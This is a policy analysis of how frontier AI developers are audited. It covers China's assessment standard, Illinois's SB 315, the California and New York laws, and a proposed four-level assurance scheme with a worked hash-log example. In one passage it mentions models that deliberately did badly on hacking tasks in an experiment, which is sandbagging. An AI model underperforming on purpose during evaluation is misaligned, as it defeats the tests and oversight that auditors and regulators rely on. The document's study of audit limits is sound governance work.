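A 2024 technical standard sets out what the assessment must cover. It lists 31 risks, starting with political content that the government forbids, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. The developer can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

| Material checked | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
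|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Answers to questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

This is closer to an inspection of training data than anything in Annex XI, because someone has to read part of the data. But the sample can only show that most of the data is acceptable. If one item in 10,000 were forbidden, a reader of 4,000 random items would have about a 33 percent chance of finding one. Even then the developer would pass, since the standard allows up to 160 unacceptable items in a sample of that size. The standard also requires automated checks on at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent, but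 these can find only what their keywords and classifiers detect.

Officials can look beyond the developer's paperwork. The Interim Measures require a company under inspection to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to give officials technical help. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials were reviewing training data and safety procedures and testing models with large numbers of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

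An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a special CAC team came to the office and carried out its audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time, for reasons unclear to its staff. They asked people at other companies for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is one unnamed employee's account, so it does not show how often officials visit or how closely they examine the data. Keeping the reasons for a failure vague may make it harder for companies to prepare for the test, but it also means that an honest company does not know what to fix.

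## Illinois's audit law and the proposal for graded audits

The European Commission and China's internet regulator use their own officials or appointed experts to examine AI developers. Illinois will instead make each large developer hire an outside auditor. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

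### Which companies need an audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't specify whether abandoned work counts.

The law requires audits only of "large frontier developers", companies that train a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would be exempt, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

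From January 2027, large developers must give the state's emergency management agency a statement naming their main owners and three people to contact. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of its models. The yearly audits also start in 2028.

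### What the auditor can see

The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the law that covers the framework, false statements about risk, and the risk summaries published with new models. The audit report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what information the auditor reviewed. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other parts of the law, so the audit need not cover them directly. An auditor will still see some of the company's incident records, because the framework must explain how the company handles incidents.

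The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. This probably covers logs, test results and code when the auditor needs them to check a promise. But the law doesn't mention interviews, so an auditor could read the minutes of the meeting where the company approved a model but have no right to question anyone who was there. Auditors should therefore insist that their contracts include the right to interview staff.

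Employees who talk to an auditor may also lack protection. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside auditors. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act still applies and may fill part of the gap, but after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, few engineers will want to rely on uncertain protection. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list.

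### What happens if a developer withholds something

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Under the law's wording, even officials who ask for access may receive a redacted version, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the developer as giving regulators the audit report itself. But the law exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years.

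The law sets no separate penalty for refusing an auditor a document. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the law requires, but a court would have to agree. Lying to the auditor is riskier for the company, because the ban on materially false or misleading statements about risk isn't limited to public statements. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

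The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first audit could therefore save about as much as it risked in fines, and embarrassment would probably deter it more than the fine would.

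Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege before an audit, and warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". The law doesn't specify whether an auditor may see privileged documents. The dispute over OpenAI's deleted datasets suggests that an argument about this could last a long time.

### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same core template as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the starting dates and reporting deadlines of the two older laws.

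| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration-style disclosure | No | Yes | Yes |
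| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

In California and New York, officials depend mainly on the developer's own documents. If a company doesn't report an incident, officials may never learn of it unless an employee speaks up, which makes California's whistleblower protections especially important. An Illinois auditor can compare the company's incident logs with its framework. Officials in the other two states will be able to read the published version of the audit.

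The federal government has concentrated on models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes this access from the access given to independent evaluators, whose purpose is assurance. Early access lets officials test what a model can do, but it doesn't give them the developer's training logs or staff messages. Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but those rules must include independent audits, so early access alone would not be enough.

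### Auditing a company against its own rules

Illinois tells developers which subjects their frameworks must cover but leaves most of the content to them. Suppose one company promises not to use any model internally that solves more than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and a competitor sets its limit at 80 percent. Each has a model that solves 50 percent. The first company uses its model for a week before noticing that it exceeds the limit, and its auditor reports a material deviation. The second uses its model all year and gets a clean report. Someone who read only the auditors' conclusions would trust the second company more, even though it used an equally capable hacking model for much longer.

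The law may encourage weak promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Company lawyers will prefer phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" to numbers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally require companies only to have some kind of safety policy.

The best argument for starting this way is that no one has a better set of rules ready. Standards bodies often take years to revise a standard, while AI capabilities can change within months, so a limit legislators wrote in 2026 might make little sense by the first audit. Companies have already made their own promises and can hardly complain that they are unreasonable. The audits should also show which promises are too vague to check. A developer can't quietly weaken its framework, because it must publish any material change, with a justification,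 within 30 days.

This is a reasonable first step if readers can see how demanding each framework is. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's practices with both its own policies and industry best practice. They also mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private organisations find efficient ways to stay below it. A government limit would prevent a company from passing an audit by setting itself an easy target.

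### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents, some key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
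| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, chip-use records, staff in several departments | Careless practices, favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undeclared training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several organisations |
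| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and in January 2026 they thought it would be practical by the middle of the year. They were unsure about the higher levels, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, though the team studied only one question.

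The higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor who assesses a public chatbot correctly can still be wrong about its developer, for example if staff use a more capable research model with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The same error can occur when an auditor tests a model carefully and the company later gives it new tools or relaxes a filter.

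Illinois's law doesn't specify a level, but it requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, so AAL-2 seems to fit the law better.

A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's certification lapse or lose a level when something important changes, and that a new model or serious incident trigger another review.

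### How much deception an audit can detect

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. Volkswagen hid its software from regulators for years, and an AAL-2 audit could miss a deception like that.

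AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say that someone who believed the company would cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for that situation and think verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require it. AAL-4 auditors would test hardware samples for tampering, sometimes destroying them, and pay whistleblowers who reported hidden computing.

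A clean Illinois report at AAL-2 would therefore be good evidence that a company is organised and reasonably careful, but much weaker evidence that it is honest. The auditor should state the assurance level on the first page so that readers don't mistake evidence of care for evidence of honesty.

### The same claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a company's framework bans internal use of any model that solves more than half of 200 hacking tasks. The company says that nobody broke this rule in 2028.

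At AAL-1, the company tells the auditor that its staff used two models. The auditor spends three weeks testing them and finds that they solve 62 and 81 of the tasks. The auditor also reads the company's policy, interviews the head of safety and gets a signed statement that staff used no other models. The auditor can conclude that both declared models were below the limit, but is relying on the company for the claim that there were no others. If a research team had spent the summer using a newer checkpoint that solves 130 tasks, the auditor would probably not have found out.

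At AAL-4, the auditors start with the company's 100,000 chips. They need a log that records a hash of the model used in every job and that the company cannot secretly rewrite. Adding up chip-hours would not be enough, because the research team might need only 16 of the chips, or 0.016 percent. The auditors compare the logged hashes with those of the two declared models and find one that matches neither. They obtain that model's checkpoint, test it themselves and establish that the company's claim is false.

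If every hash had matched, the auditors could have said with very high confidence that no undeclared model had run on the chips they monitored. Surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would help them find chips they didn't know about. They would still need to consider whether a model had deliberately done badly on the hacking tasks, as some did in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. Even a perfect AAL-4 audit would not establish whether half the tasks was a sensible limit.

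### Too few auditors, and who pays them

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand AI testing, computer security, corporate governance and sometimes biology. Few organisations have all these skills. Illinois lets auditors qualify through experience hiring or contracting with specialists, so an accounting firm could lead an audit and bring in an AI testing group. Brundage and colleagues support such teams if one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole result. They also propose accreditation, and extra training for academic researchers who already have many of the technical skills.

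Auditors may also turn down the riskiest companies because a lawsuit could cost them far more than their fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices, but not blanket immunity. They warn that requiring more audits than the available experts can do well encourages auditors to cut corners. Illinois left almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits, which gives firms some time to prepare.

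The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues consider this payment ban necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract if its report is harsh. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. A specialist firm that earns $4 million a year would get a quarter of its income from one $1 million audit.

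Staff can have conflicts of interest too, since many AI experts own shares in AI companies. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose conflicts among the people involved. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Under their proposal, someone other than the audited company would pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

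The proposal for graded audits also includes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company accounts after the Enron scandal. Illinois has no such body for AI. But it already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, and it could choose the auditors itself and pay them from a similar fee. This would remove the auditor's main reason to please the company, although the state would need enough expertise to choose well.

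### Keeping the developer's secrets

Developers worry that outsiders will leak what they see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts about this for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported paper from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They identify seven risks, including model theft, stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that stays open after the work ends.

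In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Both cases support the worry that a company's security depends partly on the outsiders it lets in, though neither involved an auditor reading records.

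An auditor checking whether staff followed a framework usually needs decision records and logs more than a copy of the model, which makes theft of the model less likely. But Hurel and colleagues point out that someone who learns enough about a developer's training methods and data may be able to build a similar model without the original.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers should match their precautions to the kind of access instead of restricting everything. They recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and making both sides responsible for security. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers. A few people see the confidential material and stay out of any decision where knowing it could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues add that a secure room must also hide the auditor's tests from the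 company, which could otherwise prepare for the next ones.

Illinois allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying and to make auditors work on company premises. These rules can protect a training method, but an auditor who has to read thousands of pages without writing anything down will miss contradictions between them. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes about access quickly, but Illinois doesn't provide for any. An auditor who finds the restrictions unreasonable can describe them in the report or refuse to sign it, and the attorney general might intervene.
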